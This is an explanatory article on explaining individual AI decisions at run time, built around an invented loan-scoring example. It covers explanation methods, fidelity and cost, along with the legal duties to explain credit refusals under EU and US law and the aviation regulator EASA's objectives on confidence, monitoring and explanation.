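# Explaining AI decisions at run time: what evidence is required, what it costs and how it is judged

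## What does it mean to explain a decision at run time?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops methods for showing people why an AI system produced a given output. Part of the field deals with run time, the period after development and testing when the system is making real decisions. An explanation at run time usually covers a single decision, such as why a bank's software rejected a particular applicant or why a hospital's software classified a particular patient as ready to come off a ventilator. The explanation may have to appear with the decision, or someone may ask for it months later.

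Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, trace the problem of explaining AI decisions back to MYCIN, a 1970s medical program with a substantial explanation component. MYCIN used rules that people had written, whereas most current systems learn from data, and what they learn is seldom in a form that anyone can read. The terminology is still unsettled. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a specification from two international standards bodies, notes that "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" are competing terms for much the same idea. It defines explainability as the property of an AI system that enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour. By this definition, an explanation can be adequate for a data scientist but not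 for a loan applicant.

### How a trained model decides

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Training runs the function on past examples and adjusts the numbers until its outputs match the known results well enough. At run time the numbers usually stay fixed. The model calculates a score from the inputs, and a cut-off turns the score into a decision. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) writes this as a scoring function $f$ whose sign gives the decision, so the cut-off is zero. A lender that approves every score above 0.50 uses the same method with a cut-off of 0.50.

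A person can follow the arithmetic in a small model. Logistic regression, for example, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A neural network sends the inputs through many layers of multiplication and nonlinear steps, and one prediction can take millions of multiplications, according to *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*. The network's owner could print out every number. However, Sheh and Monteath (2026) note in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that even a complete record of how a program reached its decision, such as a dump of the computer's memory at every instruction, would be unusable for all but trivial problems. An explanation therefore has to leave out most of the calculation, and much of the difficulty is in choosing what to keep.

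In an invented example, a lender's model scores loan applications on income (I), debt (D) and missed payments (M), and the lender approves any application that scores above 0.50. One applicant scores 0.30, so the lender refuses the loan. The table shows the score when only the listed inputs are set to this applicant's values and the rest are set to average values.

| Inputs with the applicant's own values | Score | Above 0.50? |
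|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | Yes |
| I | 0.48 | No |
| D | 0.55 | Yes |
| M | 0.45 | No |
| I + D | 0.40 | No |
| I + M | 0.35 | No |
| D + M | 0.40 | No |
| I + D + M (the real application) | 0.30 | No |

The average applicant in the top row, who would have got the loan, is the baseline, the reference input against which the real one is compared. Answering "why was I refused?" then means explaining the drop of 0.30 between the top row and the bottom one. Even here the answer isn't obvious, because how much income "contributed" depends on which of the real applicant's other values have already been substituted. Giving the average applicant this person's income lowers the score by 0.12, but the same change lowers it by 0.15 if the debt is already in place and by 0.10 if the missed payments are. An explanation method therefore needs a rule for dividing the total drop among the features.

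The simplest way to fill in the table is to use one average value for each missing input. Günther and colleagues describe a more general method, which averages the model's output over many possible values of the missing inputs. Those values may come from the whole population or only from people who resemble the applicant in the known inputs, and the two choices can give different numbers for the same model and person.

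A real lender's system would include more than the model. Martens and colleagues point out that AI systems often combine several models with business rules, blacklists and other guard rails. If a blacklist had stopped the application, even a perfect account of the score would not explain the refusal.

### What kind of account, and where it comes from

A local explanation covers one output for one input, while a global explanation describes the model as a whole. To show how sharply the two can differ, Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, gives the example of a credit model that generally puts half its weight on income but refuses one applicant because of her credit history. An applicant given only the global explanation would misunderstand why she was refused.

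Explanations also differ in origin. A built-in explanation can be read from the model's own structure, as with a short list of rules or a small decision tree, where the path through the tree is the explanation. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a model that was not designed to be interpretable. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of AI that reads tissue images, notes that origin and scope are independent, although most methods in that specialty are both post-hoc and local. The two types of origin can also overlap. According to *Methods Overview*, multiplying each input in a linear regression by its weight and subtracting the average effect gives exactly the same result as the Shapley value, a well-known post-hoc method.

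Martens and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that the post-hoc approach deals with one opaque algorithm by adding another. Sheh and Monteath worry that any single decision is compatible with an infinite number of explanations, only one of which matches the process that produced it, and that the person who receives an explanation may be unable to tell whether it is the matching one. They accept this for a household robot that has to account for a surprising detour, where an acceptable explanation may be enough. For accident investigation or legal compliance, they want the explanation to come from the decision process itself.

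The explanation itself can take several forms:

- An attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output, for instance how much of the 0.30 drop belongs to missed payments.
- A counterfactual names a change to the input that would have changed the decision: with average income and an average payment record, this applicant would have scored 0.55 and got the loan.
- A rule states a condition under which the decision stays the same whatever the other inputs are.
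- A similar example shows earlier cases that resemble this one, together with their outcomes.
- A written rationale gives reasons in ordinary sentences, often from a component that learned to write them by imitating human explanations.

These explanations differ in how directly they depend on the model. Anyone with access to the lender's model can check the counterfactual above by running the changed application through it once. *Methods Overview* describes attributions as closer to a second model laid over the first, and therefore less suitable for justifying high-stakes decisions.

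Researchers disagree about how much a single local explanation reveals about a complicated model. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if the functions that fit both the prediction and the explanation form a simpler family than those that fit the prediction alone. They measure simplicity by Rademacher complexity, which gauges how well a family of functions can fit random noise. The paper proves that counterfactuals are not informative about a model known only to be differentiable (roughly, smooth), and that Shapley-based attributions are not informative about decision trees in general. A sufficiently flexible function can match the explanation for one applicant and still give any output for the next. Explanations become informative if the developer can vouch that the model is simple or robust, or can show that the explanation holds for a whole neighbourhood of similar cases.

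This demanding standard concerns what an outsider can infer about the model as a whole. An applicant who learns that a certain changed application would have passed has learned something true about her own case, however the model behaves elsewhere. The result is much more damaging for an auditor, who needs to know how the model behaves in other cases.

### Who asks, and when

An explanation can come before a decision, at the same time or afterwards. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) combines these three timings with eight groups of people who might want an explanation. The table lists six of the groups, with the timing and scope the paper assigns to each.

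| Who | Examples | When | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Vehicle or medicines agency | Before deployment | Global |
| Service provider | Company that vouches for the system | Before deployment | Global |
| Expert user | Clinician, remote pilot | With the decision | Local and global |
| End user | Car driver, online shopper | With the decision | Local |
| Prediction-recipient | Mortgage applicant, patient | With the decision, or later for a legal challenge | Local |
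| Accident investigator | Transport safety board | After an incident | Local and global |

The other two groups are lawyers and courts, who have to settle liability, and insurers, who may require more evidence than the regulator does. The affected person is the person the system makes a decision about, and the operator is the person who works with the system, such as a clinician or loan officer. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions, in this case the lender.

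McDermid and colleagues based the scheme on their experience with developers, industry and regulators, and they call for empirical work to confirm it, so it is better read as an account of likely needs than as a finding. Some of it follows from logic alone. The early rows are global because there is nothing local to explain until a decision exists. An explanation that comes with the decision has to arrive in time for the operator to act on it, and one that comes afterwards depends on somebody having kept the data. McDermid and colleagues also doubt that every group could use every explanation it might in theory receive. They think a real-time explanation would probably be of little use to the driver of an automated car, though the same car's record could matter a great deal to an investigator.

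Explanations are also useful outside run time. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a safety research centre at the University of York, lists four reasons for wanting them: to justify a decision, to correct errors during training, to improve performance and to discover what the system has learned. Only the first necessarily concerns a decision already made, and the technical methods are least sufficient for that purpose.

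### Describing a decision and justifying it

McDermid and colleagues distinguish a descriptive explanation, which shows how a model reached its output, from a normative one, which gives good reasons for the output. XAI methods supply only descriptive explanations. In their worked example, two neural networks predicted whether intensive-care patients were ready to come off mechanical ventilation. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 86.5% and 87.1%. An attribution method showed that the first gave almost no weight to ethnicity, gender or age, while the second gave more to age and gender. A regulator would want to know this, but people still have to judge what it implies about bias. McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the first network is less biased, since blinding a model to such characteristics rarely removes the risk of bias and can make it worse.

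Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, explain why the two are so easy to confuse. A model is inscrutable if nobody can say what its rules are, and nonintuitive if the rules are known but make no sense to anyone. A sensible description of the rules solves the first problem. Solving the second requires explaining why the rules are what they are, which means looking at how people developed the model. Martens and colleagues compare two questions that differ in a similar way: why the system denied someone credit, and why that person is not creditworthy. The table for the loan case addresses only the first question.

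Górski takes the argument furthest by comparing a bank to a judge. People expect a judge to give facts, legal provisions and an argument that connects them, not a report of her mental processes. Górski wants the same from a bank, and reads European law as requiring this kind of justification in addition to the technical explanation. But a judge's written reasons may have little to do with what led her to the decision, and a bank could likewise send a lawful letter justifying a decision that its model made on other grounds. The applicant in the loan case therefore has reason to want both accounts. Finding out whether missed payments lowered the score requires examining the model, but only the lender can explain why they should count.

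### What to measure

Latency is the time from a request to its answer. *XAI-on-RAN* (2025), a study of AI for mobile networks, splits it into three parts:

$$T_{\text{total}} = T_{\text{inf}} + T_{\text{xai}} + T_{\text{comm}}$$

The total time consists of the time to run the model, the time to produce the explanation and the time to pass data between components. The second is the explanation overhead. In that study, it is typically under 10% of the model's running time when the explanation comes from the model's internal calculations, and a multiple of that running time when the method has to run the model repeatedly.

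Such work can be conveniently measured in model calls, each of which is one run of the model on one input. The lender's decision took one call, and filling in the whole table takes eight. Some methods exploit the model's internal structure, so their speed also depends on that structure. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) applied the same attribution method to two detectors of network attacks, both built from decision trees. Explaining 5,000 samples took 700.759 seconds for one detector and 1.471 seconds for the other, or about 0.14 and 0.0003 seconds per sample.

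"Performance cost" can mean this computing time or the predictive accuracy a deployer may lose by choosing a simpler model for its built-in explanation. A post-hoc method takes computing time but leaves the model's predictions unchanged. A short rule list serves as its own explanation, so it needs almost no extra computing time, and it may or may not predict as well as the model it replaces.

Fidelity, which many researchers call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and suggests that the worst case may be a judge who relies on a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending. Explaining the loan refusal by unstable employment would also be plausible but unfaithful, because the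 model has no input for employment stability. Most unfaithful explanations are harder to catch, because a complex model has no directly observable reasoning to compare them with. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes fidelity as an open validation problem because the results vary across tasks and models.

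Usefulness is how far an explanation improves what its recipient decides, detects or can contest. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes working out a ceiling for it before any person sees the explanation. Take an ideal reasoner who faces the same decision as the recipient. Let $R_X$ be the score that this reasoner can expect with full use of the model's inputs, and $R_\varnothing$ the score with background knowledge alone. The difference,

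$$\Delta_E = R_X - R_\varnothing,$$

is the most that an explanation could add by helping someone extract what the inputs contain. If it is close to zero for a loan officer's task, no explanation of those inputs will improve the officer's decisions, however faithful it is. A large value promises nothing by itself, since real officers may ignore the explanation or misread it, and only a trial with people can show whether they do.

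## What must the person affected by a decision be told?

A refused loan applicant has a right to an explanation in both the European Union and the United States, but the laws differ in what triggers the right and what the lender must tell her. In the EU, the right comes from data protection law, the AI Act and consumer credit law, which overlap. In the United States, the main duty to explain comes from credit discrimination law, which dates from the 1970s and applies whether a person or a model made the decision.

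### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and for the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision under Article 22, so a lender that approves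 or refuses purely by whether the score exceeds 0.50 is clearly covered.

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which has no binding force of its own. According to Górski, some scholars found only a limited right to be informed in the binding articles, and several courts were equally cautious. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court held that a company had to disclose only aggregate weights, a form of global explanation, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view.

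Lenders often buy scores from credit agencies. This created another difficulty, because the agency could argue that it had made no decision, and the lender could argue that its decision was not automated. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), a case about a German credit agency. According to Górski, the court ruled that the agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. Article 22 would therefore probably still apply if the lender added a loan officer who almost always follows the score.

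### The Dun & Bradstreet case

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22 of the Court of Justice of the European Union, is the leading authority on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy enough.

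Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order, claiming that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her. The Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency in October 2019. It found that CK could not understand from the agency's account how it had arrived at her score, since the agency had told her little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The ruling became final, but Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing it, refused. The council thought the agency had already met its obligation, even though the agency had disclosed nothing further since the ruling.

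CK went to court again, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what the agency ought to disclose. The expert's list included CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court had particular reason to worry about accuracy, because the agency had disclosed to CK a score showing very good credit standing but had actually profiled her as unable to pay €10 a month.

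The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the workings of the automated decision and its result. The explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and intelligibly, so that she can understand which of her data the system used. The organisation must explain the system even if it is complex.

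The court held that an organisation cannot comply merely by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail. It reasoned that neither would be concise and intelligible enough to let people put their point of view and contest the decision, which is the purpose of the right. The expert's formula, however complete, would therefore not have been a sufficient answer to CK. The memory dump that Sheh and Monteath describe would fail for the same reason.

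For profiling of this kind, the court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a much simpler explanation as sufficient, one that tells CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the judgment doesn't use that term. The judgment leaves the choice to the national court, so counterfactuals aren't compulsory. In the loan case, the lender could tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with both an average income and an average payment record. The judgment gives no rule for choosing which changes to report, and there may be a great many when a model has many inputs.

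The word "actually" also makes fidelity part of the legal duty, in effect. A clear letter does not satisfy Article 15(1)(h) if it describes a calculation other than the one used. If CK's disclosed score did not match the actual profiling, the agency had to explain the mismatch.

The court ruled that an organisation that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the information includes other people's personal data. The court also held that the GDPR precludes a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access where it would endanger a business secret. In practice, the conflict between access and secrecy may often be smaller than it looks, because the formula, which a lender most wants to protect, is the part that helps the applicant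 least.

The judgment settled part of an open debate. A month earlier, *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025), a study of what legal experts expect from explanation methods under the GDPR, had listed transparency thresholds and the contestability of explanations among the areas for legal discussion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the content of the right as "now known" and says it is an account of how the person's data led to the result, sufficient for checking and contesting it. That may be too confident. The court fixed the purpose of an explanation and excluded two extremes, but a lender still has considerable freedom between them over how much detail to give.

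### The AI Act and its changed timetable

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, and Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Article 13 concerns the deployer, the organisation that buys or uses such a system. The provider, the company that develops it, must make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and supply instructions that cover its capabilities and limitations. Article 13 gives the loan applicant nothing directly, but the lender may depend on the provider's information when answering her, especially if the lender bought the model.

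Article 86 gives the affected person the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers decisions based on the output of any Annex III system, except those used in critical infrastructure, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it can also cover a decision by a loan officer who weighs the system's score against other evidence. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, had campaigned for the right. Its paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without knowing why they were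 taken.

Shortly before most of the Act was due to apply, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 13. Those sections will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The legislators said they postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule.

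Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, and the amending regulation does not change its wording. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general application date stays the same for provisions without their own date. On a plain reading, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

A lender could still contest this by arguing that Article 86 covers high-risk systems and that no credit model has that status until December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among the postponed ones. The applicant could answer that Annex III already lists credit scoring and that nothing in Article 86 requires her to wait. The lender may have a better argument in the amended Article 111(2). If a high-risk system is in service before the relevant date for Chapter III, the Act applies to its "operators" only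 if its design changes significantly afterwards. That term includes deployers. Read literally, this could keep an unchanged credit model outside Article 86 indefinitely. The preamble describes the provision as a grace period for providers, which gives the applicant some basis for a narrower reading.

### Credit law in Europe and the United States

A more specific rule has applied to ordinary consumer loans in the EU since 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which member states implement through national law, gives consumers a right to a clear and comprehensible explanation of their creditworthiness assessment. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. Consumers can also give their views and ask the lender to review the decision. These rights apply whenever the assessment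 involves automated processing of personal data, with no need to prove that the decision was fully automated or that the lender drew strongly on an automated score.

Górski argues that this displaces Article 86 for credit scoring, because Article 86(3) limits the AI Act's right to cases that other EU law does not already cover. But the limit applies only "to the extent" that another law provides the right, so if Article 86 requires more about the AI system's role than the directive does, that part may still apply. Górski also finds the directive's terms vague. An account of the "logic" could mean anything from a statement that the lender used AI to a complete set of formulas. Because the GDPR uses similar wording, *Dun & Bradstreet* is the most natural guide to how much detail is required.

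In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The lender can include the reasons in that notice or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to request them. The lender must give the principal reasons, and can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

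The official commentary on Regulation B suggests two ways to select reasons from a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. Both comparisons are simple for a scorecard that awards separate points for each factor. They are harder to apply to the loan model, because the effect of income depends on the other inputs, so the applicant has no single "income score" to compare. Her case is still fairly clear, because debt has the smallest effect whether we start from the average applicant or from her real application. Starting from the average applicant, her missed payments lower the score by 0.15, her income by 0.12 and her debt by 0.05. Starting from her real application, replacing either her missed payments or her income with the average raises the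 score by 0.10, and replacing her debt raises it by 0.05.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued two circulars on complex models. Circular 2022-03 stated that a lender had to give specific and accurate reasons even if its algorithm was too complicated to understand. It also warned that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, so a lender that used them had to be able to validate the approximation. Circular 2023-03 stated that a lender could not tick the nearest item on the bureau's sample checklist of common reasons if that item didn't reflect the real reason. For instance, the checklist includes "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", but the loan model has no input for the amount requested, so ticking that box would misdescribe the decision.

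A circular only sets out the bureau's interpretation of the law, and the bureau can withdraw it, as it did with dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. Anyone who intends to rely on either circular should check whether it is still in effect. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it applies even if the circulars are withdrawn.

### What the loan applicant would receive

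| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Content | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Person whose data the system used | Procedure and principles actually applied to her data; significance and consequences | On request, normally within a month |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Supply of a high-risk system | Deployer | Capabilities, limitations and how to interpret outputs | With the system; duty starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
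| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decision based on the output of an Annex III system | Affected person | Role of the AI system; main elements of the decision | On request; the article sets no deadline |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | Consumer | Logic, risks, significance and effects on the decision | On request |
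| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Refusal of credit, by any method | Applicant | Specific principal reasons | Notice within 30 days, with the reasons or an offer to supply them |

A letter aimed at the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive might read:

> Our computer system refused your application automatically. It used your income, your existing debt and your record of missed payments. Your score was 0.30, and we lend only above 0.50. With either an average income or an average payment record, you would have scored 0.40, which is still too low. With both, you would have scored 0.55 and we would have approved the loan. You can correct your data, tell us your view and ask a member of staff to review the decision.

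If Article 86 also applies, the lender should explicitly state the system's role, perhaps by adding: "The system calculated the score and compared it with our limit. No member of staff considered your application before we refused it." The GDPR letter in this case already covers most of the "main elements".

The American notice could be far shorter:

> We cannot approve your application. The principal reasons are your missed payments and your income.

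The applicant learns from the European letter what would have changed the result, and from the American notice which factors counted most against her. The American notice has the advantage that she receives it without a request, or is at least told that she can make one. It may also be easier to check against a list of attributions, but it doesn't show her that improving only one of the two factors would not have changed the result.

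### Whether technical explanations satisfy these duties

The European letter was easy to write because the model has only three inputs. SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, warns in a white paper that credit scoring may come to depend on correlations among hundreds of interacting variables. A lender with such a model would need an explanation method to work out what to put in the letter, and several legal scholars doubt that the existing methods are good enough.

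In *How should AI decisions be explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) derive requirements for explanations from several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability. They conclude that each area requires different properties and that current methods do not fully provide them. Their main concerns are whether the explanation is correct and whether the method can indicate its confidence. These shortcomings are partly technical, so better methods could in principle address them.

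Górski's objection would apply even if the numbers were perfect. He calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" when they comply with transparency rules on paper but give the consumer nothing she can act on. His evidence includes earlier studies, including his own, in which lawyers were unsure how to interpret the output of common explanation methods. Some of those explanations were passages of text in which the software had marked the most relevant fragments, so the studies are only indirect evidence of how a loan applicant would understand three factors and a cut-off. They are better evidence against sending her the raw output. *Dun & Bradstreet* supports that narrower point, since an unexplained table of attributions could easily fail the intelligibility requirement.

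*An uninterpretable right* extends the criticism to counterfactuals. It argues that legal explanations presuppose causes that people can understand and reasons that justify the result, and that most machine-learning systems can't meaningfully provide either. A counterfactual shows that the applicant would have got the loan with a different income and payment record, but not that those are fair grounds for refusing her. That is true, but requiring a justification goes further than the Court of Justice did when it suggested that a counterfactual could be sufficient for profiling.

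The most useful reply comes from Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, although they did not write it as one. They treat an explanation method as a source of content that somebody still has to put into suitable words, and ask which methods provide the best content for each article of the AI Act. For Article 86, they derive three requirements from the text and its purpose. The explanation should be faithful, robust (similar cases should get similar explanations, and manipulation should be difficult) and sparse, meaning that it names few features. They rate ten methods from 1 to 5 on each property, divide by 5 and average the results:

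$$S = \frac{w_{\text{faithful}} + w_{\text{robust}} + w_{\text{sparse}}}{3}$$

SHAP, an attribution method based on Shapley values, scores 1.00 for faithfulness, 0.80 for robustness and 0.60 for sparsity. These give it an overall score of 0.80, the highest of the ten methods. Anchors, which searches for short if-then rules, is second with 0.68. DiCE, a counterfactual method, scores 0.67, losing points because its answers change from run to run. LIME, which fits a simple model around the case in question, scores 0.40.

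The decimals make these scores look more reliable than they are. ChatGPT produced the first ratings, and Sovrano and colleagues then revised every one by comparing the methods in the literature, so a score is meaningful only relative to the other nine methods. The top rating for faithfulness also assumes exact Shapley values, which are often too slow to compute, and Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that approximations can be less faithful. They varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 without changing the ranking, but that doesn't test the ratings. They also state that a high score does not prove compliance.

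The ranking gives a lender a reason to prefer one method over another, which answers part of the concern about technical quality. It does not answer Górski's objection, because none of the rated properties measures whether the lender has justified its use of a factor. How far EU law requires such a justification remains uncertain. The court's phrase, "the procedure and principles actually applied", describes what happened and does not clearly require the lender to defend it. But Górski points out that the official guidelines the court cites also call for an account of why the categories of data are considered pertinent. The European letter above gives no such account, and a cautious lender would add a sentence explaining why past missed payments help to predict whether someone will repay. Regulation B's commentary is less demanding and allows a lender to give "length of residence" as a reason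 for refusal without saying how or why it counted against the applicant.

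## What must the operator be shown, and what must be recorded?

The European letter to the refused loan applicant offers a review by a member of staff. If she accepts, a loan officer will have to judge whether the refusal was right. The officer needs to know things the letter omits, such as how reliable the score of 0.30 is and whether the lender tested the model on people like the applicant. If a court looks into the refusal two years later, the lender will have to show which version of the model it used and what the officer saw.

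Four principles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology cover most of these needs. NIST (2021), in Interagency Report 8312, proposes that explainable AI systems should meet all four:

- **Explanation:** the system delivers evidence or reasons with its outcomes and processes.
- **Meaningful:** individual users can understand the explanations.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanations correctly reflect the process that generated the output.
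- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only in the conditions its designers intended, and only when it has enough confidence in its output.

The first principle alone would allow a false or unreadable explanation, so explanations must also be meaningful and accurate. These two requirements can conflict. All eight rows of the loan table describe the model more accurately than "your missed payments and your income", but many applicants would find the short version easier to understand. The knowledge limits principle concerns whether the system should have produced an output at all. A lender that had trained its model only on salaried employees could explain a self-employed applicant's score perfectly and still have no good reason to rely on that score.

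### What the aviation regulator expects

NIST's principles are broad and set no thresholds. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has worked out similar ideas in far more detail. Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, lists numbered objectives for companies seeking approval for an AI system. EASA calls the paper a first set of usable objectives ahead of formal rules. It isn't binding, but EASA may refer to the objectives when it assesses a particular project.

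The need for explanation depends on how much authority the system has. If it only improves what a pilot perceives, for instance through a better display of nearby traffic, EASA considers the existing rules on interface design sufficient. A system that recommends a diversion route needs to provide an explanation, because the pilot has to decide whether to accept the recommendation. A system that acts automatically as part of a team with the pilot needs to provide one too. A fully autonomous system has no user to receive a live explanation, but an accident investigator would still need its records.

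Objectives EXP-04 to EXP-19 cover the evidence that accompanies individual outputs and the data behind it. The right-hand column shows what each objective might mean for the loan officer.

| Objectives | What the developer should provide | Equivalent in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04, 06, 07 | Confidence in each output; monitoring of outputs and confidence against set limits | A range around the score of 0.30 |
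| EXP-05 | Monitoring that inputs stay within the specified range and distribution | A warning if the applicant is unlike anyone in the test data |
| EXP-08, 09 | Recording of monitoring results and of the data needed to explain behaviour later | The decision record |
| EXP-10 to 12 | A clear explanation wherever the task needs one, relevant enough for the user to judge the decision | The effects of income, debt and missed payments |
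| EXP-13, 14 | Detail that suits the task, situation and user, who can adjust it where the system allows | One line for a routine check, eight rows for a dispute |
| EXP-15, 16 | Suitable timing, and more detail on request | An explanation when the officer opens the file |
| EXP-17 | A valid explanation for each relevant output | Evidence that the explanation describes this model correctly |
| EXP-18, 19 | Procedures for responding to the monitors; timely information about unsafe conditions | Instructions for handling an unreliable score |

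### Confidence and the tested range

EASA wants the confidence indication to come from actual measurements or a calculation of uncertainty. The applicant's loan score of 0.30 doesn't show how far to trust the model's rating. A common way to assess this is to retrain the model on many random resamples of the original data and compare the scores. Suppose the lender does this 20 times and the applicant's scores range from 0.26 to 0.34. All 20 scores would lead to refusal, so the decision doesn't depend on accidents of sampling. If another applicant scored 0.48 with a range of 0.41 to 0.56, the officer would have good reason to consider other evidence besides the score.

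But all 20 versions learn from the same pool of people, so they may agree and still be wrong about someone unlike anyone in it. This is why EASA also asks for monitoring of the inputs. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the developer guarantees its performance, and EXP-05 requires a check on both the range and the distribution of the inputs. Checking the range alone would miss unusual combinations. For example, the lender's test data might include incomes up to €200,000 and people with ten missed payments, but nobody with both.

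Both checks help the officer decide how much weight to give the model's refusal of the loan, so EASA counts them as contributions to explainability even though neither explains why the model refused. They can also need little computation, because comparing three inputs with stored limits takes no model calls. They are of little use, though, if the officer has no instructions for responding to a warning, and EXP-18 is meant to ensure that the officer has them. Under NIST's knowledge-limits principle, the loan system should stop automatically deciding cases that trigger a warning, and the lender could send them to an officer.

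### Relevance, detail and timing

EASA considers an explanation relevant if the person receiving it can use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate. It suggests that an explanation might include the system's goal, the assumptions behind its training, the steps or weights that led to the output, the contextual elements it analysed, any trade-off between risk and economic needs, and the sources of its data. For example, two pilots in one cockpit should know whether they are relying on the same weather source.

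Attribution methods can supply the weights, but most of the other items come from design documents or the system's data feeds, so a developer could meet much of EXP-12 without any explanation method. The loan officer might learn more from the date of the credit agency's data than from more precise attributions.

EASA sees a trade-off in the level of detail between leaving the user with too little understanding and giving them too much to process. It expects novices to need more detail than experts, and suggests that users who trust the system may accept less. This could be risky if their trust is misplaced, because they would see less of the evidence that might correct it. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that operators may trust a system's outputs too much or too little.

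When a system should explain an action depends on the action and on how much time the crew has. A system that can lower the landing gear should inform the crew before it does so, because the action changes how the aircraft performs. In a time-critical situation, however, EASA sees "no need or benefit" for the user in a real-time explanation, and would provide it afterwards. This is plausible because a pilot with a few seconds to react can hardly read an explanation, judge the action and still respond.

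EASA's guidance on detail differs slightly, because it expects users in "more time-critical situations" to need concise explanations. The two positions are compatible if urgency is a matter of degree, but EASA doesn't state how many seconds a user needs before a short explanation becomes useful, so developers would have to find out by testing with users. Even in an emergency, EXP-19 calls for timely information about unsafe operating conditions. A warning that the inputs have left the tested range can prompt a pilot to take over, even though it doesn't explain the model's output. EASA also relies on what pilots learned in training, which it calls "latent explainability", to help them interpret the system's behaviour.

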